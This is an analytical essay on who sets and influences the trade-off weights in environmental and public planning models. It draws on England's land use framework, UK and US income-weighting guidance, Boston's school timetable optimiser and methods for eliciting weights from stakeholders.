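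Global maps of conservation priorities raise the same problem on a larger scale. Supporters argue that money for conservation is limited, and that a planner looking at one country may not realise that a species common there lives nowhere else. Critics object that such maps bypass local people. Supporters can reply that a global map only suggests where to look, and that local people can still decide what to do there. But if a donor has already committed money to the highlighted places, residents may be able to influence the design of a reserve but not refuse it. People whose valley isn't highlighted may get no money at all, however much they want to protect it.

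### Who decides in England?

The framework isn't binding. It leaves farmers and landowners to decide how to use their land, and the government doesn't intend planning authorities to consider it when they rule on applications. Its priorities could still affect those decisions through farm payments. Starting in 2027, the government plans to focus some payments on the places where they would do most for the environment, after publishing its analysis and working out the details with farmers. If Defra used the map to pay £500 a hectare for a wildflower meadow in one valley and nothing in the next, farmers in both valleys could still refuse to create one, but those in the first would forgo £500 a hectare.

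The gains may not go to the person who works the land. Tenants manage 32% of England's farmland, often in areas with high potential for change. According to the framework, past policy was designed for farmers who own their land, so tenants are often excluded from opportunities to change how they use the land they farm. The government has asked the Law Commission to review farm tenancy law, and is still working out what compensation would be fair for tenants who lose land to development.

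*Who decides how land is used?* (Wentworth, 2026), a briefing published by the UK Parliament's research service in September 2026, examines how people could share these decisions. It reports a "missing middle" between national ambitions and local decisions, because no single body is responsible for coordinating farming, planning, water and energy across a region. It also finds tension between the framework and national planning policy, as does *Planning for nature* (Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, 2026). Wentworth concludes that some combinations of uses involve conflicts that nobody can fully resolve, whereas the foreword plays down competition for land. The people making these choices don't always spell out the consequences, so it can be unclear who gains and who loses.

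Wentworth finds evidence that collaboration between public bodies, businesses and residents can improve decisions, build trust and reduce later conflict, although it takes more time and money at the start. The experts he consulted said its success depends on the law, who takes part, how much power they have, whose knowledge counts, and how well the process is run. They also said somebody accountable must still make the hard choices. Collaboration works best when it has a formal link to decisions, which a voluntary project may lack.

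People also need to join early enough to help define the problem. According to Defra's *Land use framework summary of responses*, the government's 2025 consultation asked what land use changes would be needed to meet its targets. But many of those targets were already law. In August 2026 the government published new national planning policy, which does guide decisions on where to build. In *New English planning framework a missed opportunity for communities* (2026), Tom Chance, chief executive of the Community Land Trust Network, welcomed some small changes but said the policy gave communities no new powers over the future of their area.

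## Who has the authority to set the weights, and who sets them in practice?

In most of the cases so far, a minister or public body had the legal power to approve a plan, but other people chose many of the numbers behind it. Legislatures, ministers and agencies have formal authority, which is the right to make choices that bind others. Modellers, data suppliers, consultants and whoever chose a program's default settings often have a good deal of practical influence, which is the ability to change the result with or without that right.

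A minister who set the weights personally would still not control the result, because the modeller's ranges determined which of the bay's plans won under equal weights. The minister could have settled the choice by ordering that each square kilometre of habitat be valued at £1m, but the modeller would still have decided whether bare sand counts as habitat.

People can have this influence without trying to get their way. The Great Barrier Reef researchers grouped and built their indicators in a way that gave closeness to an assumed total catch more weight than commercial fishers gave their own profit. A planner in a hurry may keep the starting value that Marxan's manual suggests for the boundary multiplier, and so decide by default how much to concentrate closures in front of one village.

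### Maass's case for the legislature

In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientist Arthur Maass helped lead the Harvard Water Program, which brought engineers, economists and political scientists together to improve the design of dams and irrigation schemes. American agencies at the time ranked water projects mainly by their economic benefits and costs to the nation as a whole. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis: Its Relevance to Public Investment Decisions* (1966), Maass objected that this ranking ignored the other purposes that public programmes usually have, such as raising incomes in a poor region.

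Maass wanted the executive to propose, and the legislature to decide, the trade-off between purposes such as raising national income and raising farmers' incomes in poor areas. Suppose Congress ruled that an extra $1 for farmers in a poor valley was worth giving up $1.50 of national income. An irrigation scheme that brought the farmers $1m and lowered national income by $1.2m would pass, while one that brought them the same amount but lowered it by $2m would fail. Engineers could then design every project to the same ratio. Unlike hydrologists, members of Congress can be voted out, and they would be voting on a general rule before they knew which dams it favoured.

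Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, had already given reasons to doubt that this would work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that people often can't state such trade-offs in advance, and discover them only by choosing between actual policies. They can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about why it is good. A farmers' representative and a conservationist might both vote for a small dam, even if they would never agree on how to weigh farm income against fish.

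The federal planning rules of 1973 adopted part of Maass's programme. Congress had told the Water Resources Council, a body of department heads, to write standards for water projects. The council's *Principles and Standards* made environmental quality an objective alongside national economic development. Planners had to prepare at least one plan emphasising each objective, and to report effects on regional development and social well-being. But the rules did not set relative weights for the two objectives. Agencies weighed them plan by plan, and Congress went on authorising individual projects.

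Congress did intervene over one value, the discount rate. The council had set it at 6⅞%, and in the Water Resources Development Act of 1974 Congress replaced that rate with a formula that then gave less than 6%. Dams cost money at the start and bring benefits for decades, so a lower rate makes them easier to justify, and many members wanted dams for their districts. Congress made the value judgement itself, as Maass had recommended, but its members had a good idea who would gain.

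The Reagan administration replaced the rules in 1983 and returned to a single federal objective, national economic development consistent with protecting the environment. Planners now had to recommend the plan with the largest net economic benefit unless the head of the department granted an exception, for example for a plan that was better for a river.

### What a pound is worth, and to whom

Governments have published explicit weights for one trade-off that runs through most public decisions, which is how much a gain to a poor household should count against a loss to a richer one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts every pound equally. Income weights correct for the idea that an extra pound matters less to people the more they have:

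weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)ᵉ

The exponent *e* determines how quickly the value of a pound falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing its own proposals, sets it at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. American guidance issued in 2023 used 1.4. Analysts adjust incomes for household size and make-up before applying the exponent.

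| Household income | Unweighted | UK guidance (*e* = 1.3) | US guidance of 2023 (*e* = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 1 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 1 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Suppose a bus scheme brings £10m of benefits to households on half the median income and costs households on the median income £15m. Without weights, the scheme has a net cost of £5m. With the British weight, the benefits count as £24.6m and the scheme has a net benefit of £9.6m. It would pass with any exponent above about 0.6, so using weights changes the result whether the exponent is 1.3 or 1.4.

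The Treasury requires analysts to show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones, and leaves decision-makers to balance the considerations. A minister can therefore see how the weighting changed the figures and disagree with it.

Analysts have rarely given ministers that opportunity. The Treasury's 2003 guidance encouraged analysts to use income weights and required them to justify not doing so. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 official analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020. Only 5 of the 489 British analyses used income weights, mostly for policies that moved money between income groups, and none of the American or European Union ones did. The sample generally leaves out tax and spending programmes, so the Treasury may have used weights more often for those. But the American officials who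 introduced weights for regulations in 2023 had cited Britain's two decades of experience, even though Britain had very little experience of using weights for regulations.

An analyst who leaves out the weights still gives everyone's pound a weight of 1. In practice, that default influenced British regulation more than the Treasury's formula did. This may be changing. *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, a Civil Service World commentary on the new Green Book, welcomes stronger encouragement to use weights. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026) examines how to apply the weights to transport schemes, including cases where the benefits pass into other markets. If a faster train raises rents, for example, part of the tenants' gain goes to their landlords, who may be much richer.

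The American weights did not last long. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, issued them in November 2023, after inviting public comments, in Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) told OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. OMB's director then replaced the companion guide for federal programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

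The 2003 circular still encourages agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but it has no income weights. It also calls for calculations at discount rates of 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 version used 2%. A benefit of $100 in 30 years' time counts as $55 at 2%, $41 at 3% and $13 at 7%. Congress did not vote on the new numbers or their removal. The president had authority over both decisions, and agency analysts across the government had to follow them.

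Economists had also challenged the weights on their merits. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. With a weight of 2.64, for instance, an agency could justify spending $2,000 of median households' money to prevent $1,000 of flood damage to a poorer household, which would be better off with the cash. The paper also warns of unequal protection from deadly risks. If people on half the median income would pay half as much as others to reduce a risk, applying the weight would make their safety count 1.32 times as much. OMB avoided this by assuming that the higher weight and the lower willingness to pay cancel out.

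Better data may not settle what the exponent should be. Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that nobody has an objective way to compare different people's wellbeing, so somebody has to choose the weights by judgement. He adds that, at the same income, the weights would probably be smaller for older people, partly because they have fewer years left. A government that took the theory seriously would have to decide whether to give a pound less weight when it goes to a pensioner. The British formula uses income alone, so it doesn't require that decision.

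### Three kinds of power

Chapman and colleagues examine forms of control that are harder to see than income weights or the person who signs the circular. They adapt the political theorist Steven Lukes's distinction between winning a decision, controlling what comes up for decision, and shaping what people take for granted. Their examples come from reinforcement learning, but each kind of power has a counterpart in conventional planning tools.

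| Kind of power | In a learned fishing quota | In a conventional planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choosing the reward and adopting the quota | Choosing the objective and adopting the plan |
| Setting the agenda | Limiting which rewards and simulations the designers can consider | Limiting which plans or technologies the model can choose |
| Defining the modelled world | Getting people to accept the simulated fishery as the real one | Getting people to accept the model's map and forecasts as given |

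Chapman and colleagues discuss a program that other researchers trained to keep a simulated world within safe environmental limits. It can use a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy or protection of nature. It would never recommend that a government ban coal, because a ban isn't one of its options. If a technology company supplied such a system, it could choose the options to suit its financial interests, even though elected politicians had the final say.

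Chapman and colleagues contrast this with climate projections, which forecast temperatures without listing possible policies. The contrast is a good one, but it applies to any optimiser that recommends decisions, not only to reinforcement learning. NESO's least-cost model can't add tidal power, and Marxan can't suggest changing fishing gear instead of closing a square. A company that sells a conventional optimiser can also keep its code secret. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that many of these problems are not specific to reinforcement learning, which passes existing power on to a new set of people.

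The paper does treat learned policies as distinctively hard to question, but the difficulty arises when a policy gives a surprising answer. Officials can query a trained program for its quota at any stock size and get an answer at once, which may be quicker than rerunning a national energy model. A solver can prove that its plan is the best one for the inputs, so if a linear program puts every wind farm in one valley, the explanation must lie in the costs, the constraints or the objective. A learned policy usually comes with no such proof. If it closes a fishery unexpectedly, the cause may be the reward, the simulation or a failure of training, and a crew that wants to dispute the reward must first rule out the other two. Evolutionary search has the same weakness.

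Chapman and colleagues also give a legal reason to worry about who would take the blame. A court could find the developer negligent only if the developer could have foreseen the harm, and the developer could reply that the program had changed as it learned from experience. That defence is more plausible for a program that keeps learning after officials start using it. In the paper's fishery, the program finishes learning before officials use it, so the developer could have tested the finished policy on a declining fish stock first.

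All of this is an argument about what could happen, because there are so few environmental uses of reinforcement learning to study. The paper recommends consulting communities that depend on the resource, letting stakeholders audit the program, and using open software, which would help with conventional models as well. Its advice to document how designers tuned and trained the program matters most for reinforcement learning, because retraining the program may cost critics too much.

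### How often do modellers ask anyone else?

Consulting people affected by a plan would spread this power more widely, but reviews of the research suggest that it is uncommon. *Participatory methods in energy system modelling and planning* (McGookin, Ó Gallachóir and Byrne, 2021) reviewed 59 studies that used participatory methods. Only ten reported any collaboration with stakeholders outside universities, and 36% interacted with participants only once. These studies had set out to involve people, so participation is probably rarer in energy modelling as a whole.

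Who took part also varied with the scale of the plan. In studies of towns and regions, researchers who wanted to bring about local change worked with community representatives. In national studies, researchers worked mostly with industry, policymakers and academic experts. Residents were therefore least involved in the models most likely to inform national policy.

Three years later, *Advancing participatory energy systems modelling* (McGookin, Süsser, Xexakis and colleagues, 2024) still found only a few well-structured examples. It also found no practical guidance on how to run such a process, so it provided some.

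Multi-criteria decision analysis is meant to work with people's priorities, but Judit Lienert, who leads a decision analysis group at the Swiss water research institute Eawag, found that even research using it doesn't involve stakeholders enough. Lienert (2023), in *Bridging Theory and Practice When Involving Stakeholders in Public Environmental Decisions*, describes this gap in two bodies of research. One is by specialists in fields such as water management, who often use simple models, and the other is by specialists in decision methods, who build sophisticated ones.

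Lienert (2026) critically reviewed the second group's work. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review's finding that many studies replace stakeholders' preferences with simplifying assumptions, standard figures or the views of a few experts, often academics. A paper can then report explicit weights that none of the people affected has seen. This does little harm in research that tests a new algorithm, but a planning office that copied the weights would turn an author's placeholder values into public policy.

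Consulting stakeholders does not guarantee them influence. Bergup and colleagues interviewed 11 stakeholders about how a German university campus should get its energy. Several named technical reliability as an important objective, but the researchers' model couldn't represent it. Others suggested using waste heat from a nearby sewage works, which the researchers left out because they had no cost data. The stakeholders could put weights only on what the model could measure.

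### Boston's school timetable

In Boston in 2017, elected and appointed officials, modellers and parents all had some power over the same optimiser. The city's public schools wanted to change their start times. A bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. If the buses have to make 300 runs, 100 buses are enough when the runs are spread evenly over three start times. If half the runs have to arrive for one start time, the district needs 150. Letting teenagers start later therefore saves money only if other children start early.

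Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the software, a conventional optimiser that combines integer programming with a step-by-step search for better timetables. It weighed bus costs against the times at which pupils of different ages would start and finish. The Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, had the formal authority. After a public survey and meetings, it voted unanimously in December 2017 for a policy with a few broad priorities: later starts for secondary pupils, fewer young children finishing late in the afternoon, suitable times for pupils with special needs, and savings on buses to spend in schools.

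District officials announced each school's times shortly after the vote. The share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. would fall from about three-quarters to 6%. But most schools would change their times, and many primary schools would start at around 7:15 or 7:30 and finish in the early afternoon. Parents protested that they couldn't rearrange their work or pay for the extra childcare. Civil rights groups warned that parents in low-paid jobs with fixed hours would find the changes hardest to manage. About two weeks after the announcement, the superintendent withdrew the timetable.

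The designers saw the episode partly as a success. In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), they write that their method lets districts explore trade-offs and choose the times that best meet a community's needs, and they cite the committee's vote for the first such reform in 30 years. The district did use their related bus-routing software, which removed 50 buses and saved about $5m a year.

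Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then head of MIT's Media Lab, defended the software but not the officials in a *Boston Globe* article titled *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked*. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, argued in *The Challenge of Equitable Algorithmic Change* (2019) that switching to a fairer timetable can itself burden families unfairly, because some can adapt to a sudden change much more easily than others.

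Goodman identified a value missing from the committee's headline priorities, which was keeping schools close to their existing times. The members had the authority to approve something like Maass's general rule, and they did, but they voted before parents could see what it meant for each school. Lindblom would have expected that people who had no objection to "later starts for teenagers" would find out how much they valued an 8:30 start for a six-year-old when they were about to lose it, as happened here.

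### When can people challenge an explicit weight?

The case for explicit weights is that ordinary politics also trades one group's interests against another's, usually without stating how much one group loses for the other's gain. Under Boston's old timetable, most teenagers started school before 8 a.m., which doctors consider bad for their health. No one had to defend that choice each year because the timetable was already in place. The optimiser showed the alternatives, and parents could name the times they objected to and the officials responsible.

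Published numbers can also reveal inconsistencies. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses an exponent of 1.0 for how quickly money loses value as people get richer, while the income weights use 1.3 for much the same idea. The Treasury's long-standing discount rate of 3.5% was the 1.0 multiplied by assumed growth of 2% a year, plus 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe. Using 1.3 would have raised the rate to 4.1%, and a benefit 50 years away would have counted for 13% of its value instead of 18%. There may be good reasons for using two figures, since estimates vary. Because both are published, anyone can notice the difference and ask for those reasons, which would be impossible if ministers had privately agreed to favour the present.

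Challenges of this kind can get a response. After several stakeholders raised concerns about discounting, HM Treasury commissioned an independent review and published the findings and its reply in the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

Explicit weights are easier to challenge than a political bargain only if people can understand and test them. A deckhand can argue about "£1m of profit per square kilometre" but can hardly argue about a habitat weight of 0.5. The indicators and constraints have to be public too, since they can matter more than the weights. Critics also need an affordable way to get the model rerun with a different number. Otherwise, it may be easier to hold someone to account for a recorded vote after an open debate than for a coefficient in a technical annex.

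NESO will consult the public on one energy pathway after the Energy Secretary has chosen it, so even well-founded objections to the trade-off will come late. In Boston, people objected after the vote but before the buses ran, when the superintendent could still stop the plan.

A weight that is open to challenge is no more likely to survive than a hidden one. Boston's proposed timetable listed its losers by school, and parents could compare it with an existing timetable whose losers had long since adapted or given up. OMB's income weights were also exposed, because they were set out in a formula that opponents could quote and a president could revoke. The rule that replaced them has no formula to attack, although it also sets a weight by counting a dollar the same whether it goes to a millionaire or a cleaner.

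## Can the weights be obtained from the people affected?

Many parents in Boston discovered their priorities only when they saw the new school timetable. An authority that wants to get its weights from the people affected has to ask questions that they can answer and that produce numbers an optimiser can use. Analysts call a structured way of doing this "elicitation". The answers depend on how the questions are asked, how the objectives are listed and who takes part.

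### Asking the same person twice

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, has people compare objectives two at a time. The reef fishery survey also used a form of pairwise comparison. Suppose an analyst asks a teacher who lives by the bay to compare habitat, profit and jobs. For each pair, she says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). She rates habitat at 3 against profit and 5 against jobs, and profit at 3 against jobs. The analyst fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions, so profit gets 1/3 against habitat.

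| | Habitat | Profit | Jobs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Profit | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Jobs | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root of each product, which gives 2.47 for habitat, 1 for profit and 0.41 for jobs. The analyst then divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

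The teacher's answers are slightly inconsistent. If habitat matters three times as much as profit, and profit three times as much as jobs, habitat should matter nine times as much as jobs, but she said five. To check consistency in the AHP, the analyst multiplies each number in the habitat row by the weight of its column, adds the results (1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 = 1.936) and divides by habitat's own weight, which gives 3.04. Consistent answers about three objectives would give 3. The analyst subtracts 3, divides by 2 (one fewer than the number of objectives), and then divides by 0.58, the average result for random answers. The teacher's consistency ratio is 0.03, well below the usual limit of 0.10. If she had called habitat and jobs equally important, it would have been 0.48, and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider her answers.

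Her answers can agree with one another, and so pass the check, without being the exchange rates that a weighted sum needs. Swing weighting is a more direct way to get these rates. The analyst describes an imaginary plan with the worst result on everything: 20 km² of habitat, £40m of profit and work for 50 deckhands. The analyst then asks which result she would most like to raise to its best level. She chooses jobs, because 450 more people would have work, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points. She then rates the other two improvements against it.

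| Objective | From worst to best | Points | Swing weight | AHP weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 to 500 deckhands | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Habitat | 20 to 80 km² | 90 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Profit | £40m to £100m | 60 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The teacher hasn't changed her mind. In the first interview she compared nature with employment in general, and in the second she compared 60 km² of seabed with nine-tenths of the fleet's jobs. But on these ranges, an optimiser using her AHP weights would give up 46 deckh
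jobs for one more square kilometre, while one using her swing weights would give up about 7. If plan A employs 500 deckhands, B 410 and C 50, the optimiser would choose C with the AHP weights and B with the swing weights.

Analysts could put the ranges into the AHP's questions but typically don't, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* They describe a wind-farm study in which analysts used another method without clear ranges. One stakeholder's weights made a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, count seven times as much as a €117m difference in investment costs. In another case, the most expensive option ranked first, which surprised two of the people whose weights had put it there.

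Stating the ranges helps but doesn't solve the problem. If every plan employed between 450 and 500 deckhands, the teacher's weight for jobs should fall sharply, but in experiments people usually adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

A choice experiment infers weights from people's choices instead of asking for them directly. The analyst writes cards that each describe a plan by a few features and a cost to the household, then shows a sample of people several pairs each and asks them to pick one card from each pair. The features vary from card to card so that the analyst can separate their effects. The analyst then fits a statistical model to find the weights that best explain the choices. In the most common model, each card has a score, and the chance that someone picks the first card over the second is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the first card's score minus the second's.

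Suppose the choices imply that each square kilometre of habitat adds 0.04 to a card's score and each pound of yearly cost takes off 0.02. A square kilometre is then worth £2 a year to a typical household. If one card has 10 km² more habitat than another and costs £10 more a year, its score is 0.2 higher, and the model predicts that 55% of people will choose it. If it costs £20 more, the model predicts an even split. Choosing between two plans is a more familiar task than dividing up points, and the cards show the ranges. But in the model, enough money makes up for any loss of habitat, and a feature the analyst leaves off the cards gets no value.

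### Splitting an objective in two

How analysts arrange the objectives can also change the weights. Most evidence for this came from experiments on students, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in real projects. They collected 61 environmental and energy cases from 25 countries and analysed 230 sets of weights, some from individuals and some averaged over groups. The cases had between 3 and 51 detailed objectives. Most cases used hierarchical weighting, in which people first divide the weight among broad objectives, such as the environment and the economy, and then divide each share among the detailed objectives under it.

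With this procedure, a detailed objective tends to get more weight if its category contains few others. If the teacher splits the weight equally between the economy, which contains only profit, and the environment, which contains five species, profit gets 0.5 and each species gets 0.1 on average. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from lists with unevenly sized groups. In 71% of them, the objectives in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third, the two groups' totals were roughly equal, as if people had paid no attention to how many objectives each group contained. On the Great Barrier Reef, willingness to comply also gained weight from being the only objective in its category.

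People often gave the most weight to the concerns with the fewest subheadings, a pattern Marttunen and colleagues call the "asymmetry bias". Their data can't prove that the list's structure caused this, because the analysts who wrote each list may have put the most important concerns in short branches of their own. The cases were also hand-picked, and many came from Switzerland and Finland. Still, it seems unlikely that the concerns people cared about most would so often happen to have the fewest subheadings.

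Experiments give stronger evidence on the effect of splitting one objective in two. When people distribute 100 points directly over a list of detailed objectives, and "habitat" is split into "seagrass" and "nesting sites for seabirds", the two together tend to get more points than "habitat" did alone, even though they cover the same habitat. Marttunen and colleagues couldn't test this with their cases, but all five experiments they reviewed found a difference. Some people showed the bias even after researchers had told them to avoid it.

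Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether training would remove the bias, using a real dispute over regulating a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided it, and some of them seem to have treated the exercise as a calculation and worked to keep their totals the same. Nearly all the local residents, the people whose weights would matter in a real decision, showed the bias. The total weight they gave a group of objectives grew in proportion to the number of items in it.

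Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected to this research's reliance on group averages. They pointed out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights, so an average can look biased even if few individuals are. That objection doesn't explain a bias that nearly every resident showed.

People may start by giving each item an equal share of the weight and then adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea to correct weights given by employees of an electricity company. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign that people simply weight everything equally. In the cases they tested, the lowest weight on a broad objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. People could still have a weaker tendency towards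 equal weights, since nobody knows how far apart the weights would have been without it.

The same uncertainty affects another of their findings. Environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22, and the environmental weight was higher in 77% of the sets. These weights may reflect what people wanted, but organisers often chose participants to cover a wide range of concerns, and few participants would have had to pay for the project.

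Long lists of objectives also cause problems. In the cases with more than 20 detailed objectives, over two-thirds of the weights were 0.05 or less. In three cases with long lists, the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues suggest trying to simplify any list of more than 15 objectives, and comparing the highest and lowest weights across the whole list before using the weights.

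### Do people have weights before anyone asks?

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed four decades of research and concluded that preferences are "remarkably labile", changing with the description of a choice and the form of the answer. If so, people may not have true weights for a biased question to distort. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) builds on Slovic's conclusion and describes an experiment with two music dictionaries, one of which had more entries but some defects. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. When separate groups each saw only one, the smaller dictionary got the higher price, probably because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can recognise a defect.

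If people work out their preferences while answering, the analyst inevitably influences them. Gregory argues that the analyst should therefore help people think, by showing them several options side by side, with each option's effects on everything they care about. This takes effort, and in an experiment he helped run with two groups of about 50 adults, those who received fuller information about the trade-offs felt more stress.

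Discussion changes preferences too, and people may not notice. Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation*, asked members of seven groups for their individual preferences about the benefits of nature, had each group deliberate until it reached a consensus, and then asked the individuals again. In five groups, no rule the researchers tried could have predicted the consensus from the first answers. The second answers did fit the consensus, so individuals' preferences had changed. Yet most of them said their preferences hadn't changed much. They may have learned something or given way to the others, and asking them afterwards is unlikely to show which.

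### Weights from a discussion

In Gregory's own approach, structured decision-making, a group starts by naming what matters to its members. An analyst helps them separate ends, such as a healthy river, from means, such as fencing off cattle. Experts then estimate how each option would affect each end, and the group discusses the trade-offs and looks for better options. On the Alouette River in British Columbia, a representative committee of 20 used this process to consider how much water a hydroelectric dam should release. The committee's objectives covered floods, recreation, the river's health, costs to residents of the province, and learning from experience.

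The committee began in sharp disagreement and ended with a unanimous recommendation to the provincial regulator. It also proposed studies of the new flows and a council of community and government representatives to act on the results. Gregory, who took part in this work, doesn't report weights from before and after, so the case is evidence that people can agree on a plan but provides little evidence about whether their values converged. He doesn't think their values need to converge, a view Lindblom would have shared.

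Deliberative multi-criteria evaluation records the weights that participants give to the criteria. Wendy Proctor and Martin Drechsler developed it by combining multi-criteria analysis with a citizens' jury, in which a small group, usually chosen at random, questions expert witnesses and then debates. Participants weight the criteria and see what their weights imply. They then hear from the witnesses, explain their differences and weight the criteria again.

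*Implementing a Process for Integration Research* (Cork and Proctor, 2005) describes an early trial on recreation and tourism in the Goulburn Broken catchment in south-eastern Australia. The jurors were natural resource managers rather than randomly chosen citizens, and many had helped to write a tourism strategy that was about to take effect. They met for a day, questioned four experts and compared five options. Their first weights ranked that strategy third. By the end they had dropped some criteria, greatly narrowed their disagreements and endorsed the strategy.

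The jurors' weights changed considerably, but the decision did not. Perhaps the jurors came to see merits in the strategy that their first weights had not reflected. They were also colleagues whose organisations already supported it, and a different result would have been awkward for them to explain. Cork and Proctor didn't expect such a limited exercise to change policy quickly.

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2008), got a more mixed result in the Howard River catchment near Darwin, where households, farms and wildlife compete for groundwater. Nine people took part in the main workshop: four from local environmental groups, three from hunting, shooting and fishing organisations, a representative of the Indigenous Larrakia Nation and the local member of parliament. Each divided 100 points among 16 criteria, then did so again after hearing from five experts. One participant left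 early, so the researchers reused that person's first weights.

Opinions moved closer together on six criteria and further apart on seven. Three others had weights too small to compare. Better information explains some of the agreement. Several participants had distrusted the water company's figures for its own pumping. After the company's manager answered their questions, the highest weight for that pumping fell from 20 points to 12. But the highest weight for risks to water quality rose from 20 to 30, while the lowest stayed at zero.

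The same future ranked first under all nine people's weights, both before and after the discussion. It limited building and farming and had no pumping by the water company. The participants then said that this future was unlikely, and that the most realistic one they would want was a compromise with more development. The exercise was meant to inform later water planning, so there was no immediate decision for it to change. It probably did more to correct factual misunderstandings than to measure values, since some participants complained that they couldn't judge how "important" a criterion was without a clear goal.

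Multi-criteria mapping, which Andy Stirling developed at the University of Sussex, doesn't seek agreement. Each person can add options to a basic list and choose their own criteria. According to the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping*, they give every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and assign weights last. The analyst records the reasons for the scores as well as the numbers. An option might do badly for one person under any assumption, but for another only under pessimistic assumptions about the science.

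In a pilot of multicriteria mapping on genetically modified crops, researchers interviewed twelve leading figures in the British debate, according to the university's *Multicriteria Mapping* page. Stirling and Mayer (2001) concluded in *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* that the method was feasible and offered modest insights for policy on growing oilseed rape. An optimiser can't use the results directly, because somebody still has to turn twelve rankings into one choice.

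The decision analyst Ralph Keeney and his colleagues interviewed elected officials and other senior decision-makers at Seattle Metro, a large utility, about its long-term plans for wastewater. *Using values in planning wastewater facilities for Metropolitan Seattle* describes how they organised the answers into a list of objectives and obtained preliminary trade-offs from several of the officials. Getting trade-offs from officials is close to what Maass wanted from Congress, since voters can remove them. But an official who has never lived beside a sewage works may give little weight to the smell, and the people who live beside one were not interviewed.

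### Missing people and refused questions

The Howard workshop had nobody from farming. The researchers had invited the growers' association, but its representative couldn't come, and a cattle farmer who had agreed to attend didn't arrive. The criterion for the value of farming and similar industries received an average weight of about 1 point in 100, and the winning future would have cut that value from $55m to $24m. CSIRO acknowledges that having growers there might have changed these results. People who are absent can also reject the outcome later. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, describes a review of freight routes in Western Australia whose participants accepted the result while the wider community kept fighting about it.

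Inviting one person from each interest is an imperfect remedy, because people don't always want what their job suggests. Finlayson and Neilson, in *Exploring community preferences for managing Blueskin estuary in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, used a reversed form of swing weighting in private interviews. When they grouped 36 people by their weights for the main goals, 32 fell into one group, including those from farming, fishing and cockle harvesting. This is a mildly encouraging sign of agreement, but many industries had only one representative, and participants came mainly from earlier workshops, word of mouth and a sign-up sheet in the library. A random draw would give people who never go to workshops a better chance of taking part, though a jury of a dozen would still be too small to measure a region's opinion.

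People can also misstate their priorities to influence the result. A fishing company that expects its weights to count has a reason to put all 100 points on profit, and *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) warns similarly about experts with a stake in the outcome. Consistency checks won't catch someone who exaggerates consistently. Discussion offers some protection because people have to defend extreme weights to others who know the fishery, but it also favors those who argue well.

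Supporters of deliberation hope that it will reduce such inequalities. Kelemen, in *deliberative valuation methodological guidelines*, lists giving marginalised groups a voice among the advantages of deliberation, and says that it needs professional facilitation. Gregory is more cautious, citing research showing that groups push members to conform and tend to discuss what everybody already knows, neglecting facts that only one or two people have. A deckhand who alone knows where the fish spawn might say nothing in front of the boat's owner. Collecting weights privately before and after the discussion, as CSIRO did, at least shows whether anyone's weights moved towards the owner's.

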